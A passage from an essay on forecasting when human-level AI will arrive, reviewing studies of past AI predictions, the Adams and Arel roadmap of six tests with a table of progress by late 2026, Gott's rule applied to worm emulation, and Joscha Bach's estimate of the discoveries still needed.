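Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 dated predictions from 257 statements about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Without the dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern, so a date in that range is very weak evidence of when AI will arrive.

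Armstrong and colleagues had reason to expect poor results from predictions of human-level AI. Research on expertise finds that experts do best when they work on similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, but someone predicting human-level AI may wait decades to find out. Experts also do better when they can break a problem into parts, which is the main argument for using a list of prerequisites.

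The evidence that explicit models beat expert judgement comes mostly from medicine and psychology, where researchers can compare a formula's predictions with thousands of known outcomes. Forecasts of human-level AI can't be tested this way because there are no past cases. The evidence is a reason to write a model down, but it doesn't show that a model based on guesses will be accurate.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of steady exponential progress in computing was more trustworthy than his own judgement. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements he made in 1999 about 2009 and rated 42% of them true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive because many were quite specific. One review that Kurzweil commissioned gave him a score of 127 out of 147.

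A careful plan by experts can also fail. In 1955 four leading researchers proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, with ten men working for two months on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement. They divided the work sensibly and recognised many of the difficulties, but greatly underestimated how long these would take to solve. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly warned that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context, though he wrongly suggested that they might be close to their limits. Armstrong and colleagues admit that by any reasonable test at the time, the Dartmouth plan would have looked more reliable than Dreyfus's predictions.

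### Steady work and new ideas

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", which people can finish with enough work and money, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had. They think people can often predict grind quite well, but that insight is much harder to predict. Their example of insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that is still unproved. They accept that many problems need both.

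They call the case for emulation one of the few that convincingly show grind might be enough. That is fair for scanning, because researchers already know how to image brain tissue and can estimate how many microscopes and years a whole brain would take. Scanning can proceed without a new idea, although one could still change those numbers, as the estimates for expansion microscopy showed.

The description fits neuroscience less well because, as Sandberg acknowledged, nobody knows how long it will take to learn to turn a scan into a working model. So Armstrong and colleagues' praise for the emulation forecast applies to only part of it.

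A rule suggested by the physicist J. Richard Gott shows how wide an honest range for an insight can be. If a problem has lasted *n* years and there is nothing special about the present moment, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is

*n* ÷ (*n* + *t*)

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years but have not been able to turn it into an accepted emulation. Gott's rule gives them a 25% chance of succeeding by about 2039, 50% by 2066 and 75% by 2146. Better instruments and AI are good reasons to think that the present is special and that success will come sooner. But the rule gives a starting range, and a forecaster who gives a much narrower one should explain why.

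Even forecasts of grind are less reliable when the forecaster is involved in the work. Armstrong and colleagues say that managers estimate well how long projects will take, as long as they aren't directly involved in them. Markram led the project whose results he predicted, and most people who forecast emulation also work on it.

### Lists that don't start from the brain

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, based their roadmap on what people learn between birth and adulthood. Its final goal, taken from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, was a machine that could learn to do most paid jobs. The twelve researchers described six tests on the way to that goal but gave no dates.

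| Test | What the machine must do | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including unfamiliar ones, from the picture, sound and score | By 2020 one design had beaten a human benchmark on 57 Atari games, but it trained on each separately |
| Preschool | Show the abilities of a young child in a real or virtual nursery | Many separate abilities, but no accepted demonstration of them together |
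| Reading | Pass the reading tests that schoolchildren take, starting with picture books | Largely achieved since about 2023 |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a story as a film, or describe a film in words | Largely achieved for short clips since 2024 |
| School | Learn in a high-school class and get on with the other students | Models pass many of the exams, but the social part seems untested |
| Coffee | Enter an unfamiliar home, find what it needs and make coffee | No robot is known to have passed |

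Machines haven't gained abilities in the order children do. They could pass university admissions exams before they could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, which Adams and colleagues say most ten-year-olds can do. AI researchers already knew that reasoning can be easier for computers than seeing and moving. Adams and colleagues had also decided against ordering the abilities, because different kinds of AI research started with different abilities. Programs based on logic began with language and inference, while deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, often began with perception.

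AI systems have passed some of these tests without reaching human level. A model can read a textbook and answer questions about it but still be unable to do the job the textbook describes. Adams and colleagues expected gaps like this and thought their list of abilities was probably neither necessary nor sufficient. No machine has passed all six tests, so nobody knows yet whether that would be enough.

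They also suggested measuring progress across 14 areas of ability, such as memory, planning and communication. If a system did well in a quarter of the areas in several of the tests, that would count as interesting progress. Half would count as very substantial progress, and 90% would mean the system was close to human level.

Measuring progress by the share of required abilities a machine already has could be badly misleading if the missing ones are essential. If a machine has 90% of what it needs and the last 10% takes another 40 years, human-level AI is still 40 years away. One requirement that Adams and colleagues borrowed from earlier work is that a machine should keep learning from experience bit by bit. Most language models can use new information within a conversation, but their connections don't change as they work. If most jobs depend on that kind of learning, high scores in other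 areas won't make up for the lack of it.

Joscha Bach, one of the twelve, later offered a shorter list. *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* (Grace, 2016) reports that he thought people first had to understand how minds represent things and how a whole mind fits together. He used known gaps in knowledge and the complexity of the genome to estimate that this would take about 12 to 200 more discoveries comparable to backpropagation.

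If people make one such discovery a year, 12 would take until 2028 and 200 until 2216. Bach's list also doesn't define discoveries precisely enough for people to count them. The transformer, the network design behind most language models since 2017, and training models on human feedback both seem good candidates. But someone else might count each as several discoveries, or as improvements to old ones.

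Language models have become far more capable since 2016, even though researchers still only partly understand how the models represent things. Engineers evidently got this far without all the understanding on Bach's list, but they may need more of it to reach human level. His expectation that AI funding would remain enormous, which didn't depend on any new discovery, has proved more accurate.

### What a list is useful for

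Even if a list of prerequisites gives an unreliable date, it can still show what people disagree about. Christiano and Sanders argued over ten numbers and ended up agreeing that their main dispute was about how much AI would speed up research. If they had only given each other a year, neither would have known what evidence might change the other's mind.

A list also shows which questions matter most. Making one row of the 2043 table certain divides the total by that row's probability. If somebody proved that AI would be cheap enough to run, the total would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. If they proved that a depression wouldn't prevent it, the total would rise only to 0.42%. Further research on running costs would therefore be far more valuable than further research on depressions. For a list of dates, the equivalent is to find the item that usually arrives last. Alstott showed that this can be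 possible even when the dates are poor.

A list also gives people signs to watch for before the final date. Success in the proposed experiment with trained flies would make one of emulation's hardest problems look more like a matter of long, routine work. If the models kept failing as the scans improved, forecasters should expect emulation later. For engineered AI, a useful sign would be a system that starts an unfamiliar job and gets steadily better at it for months without its developers retraining it.
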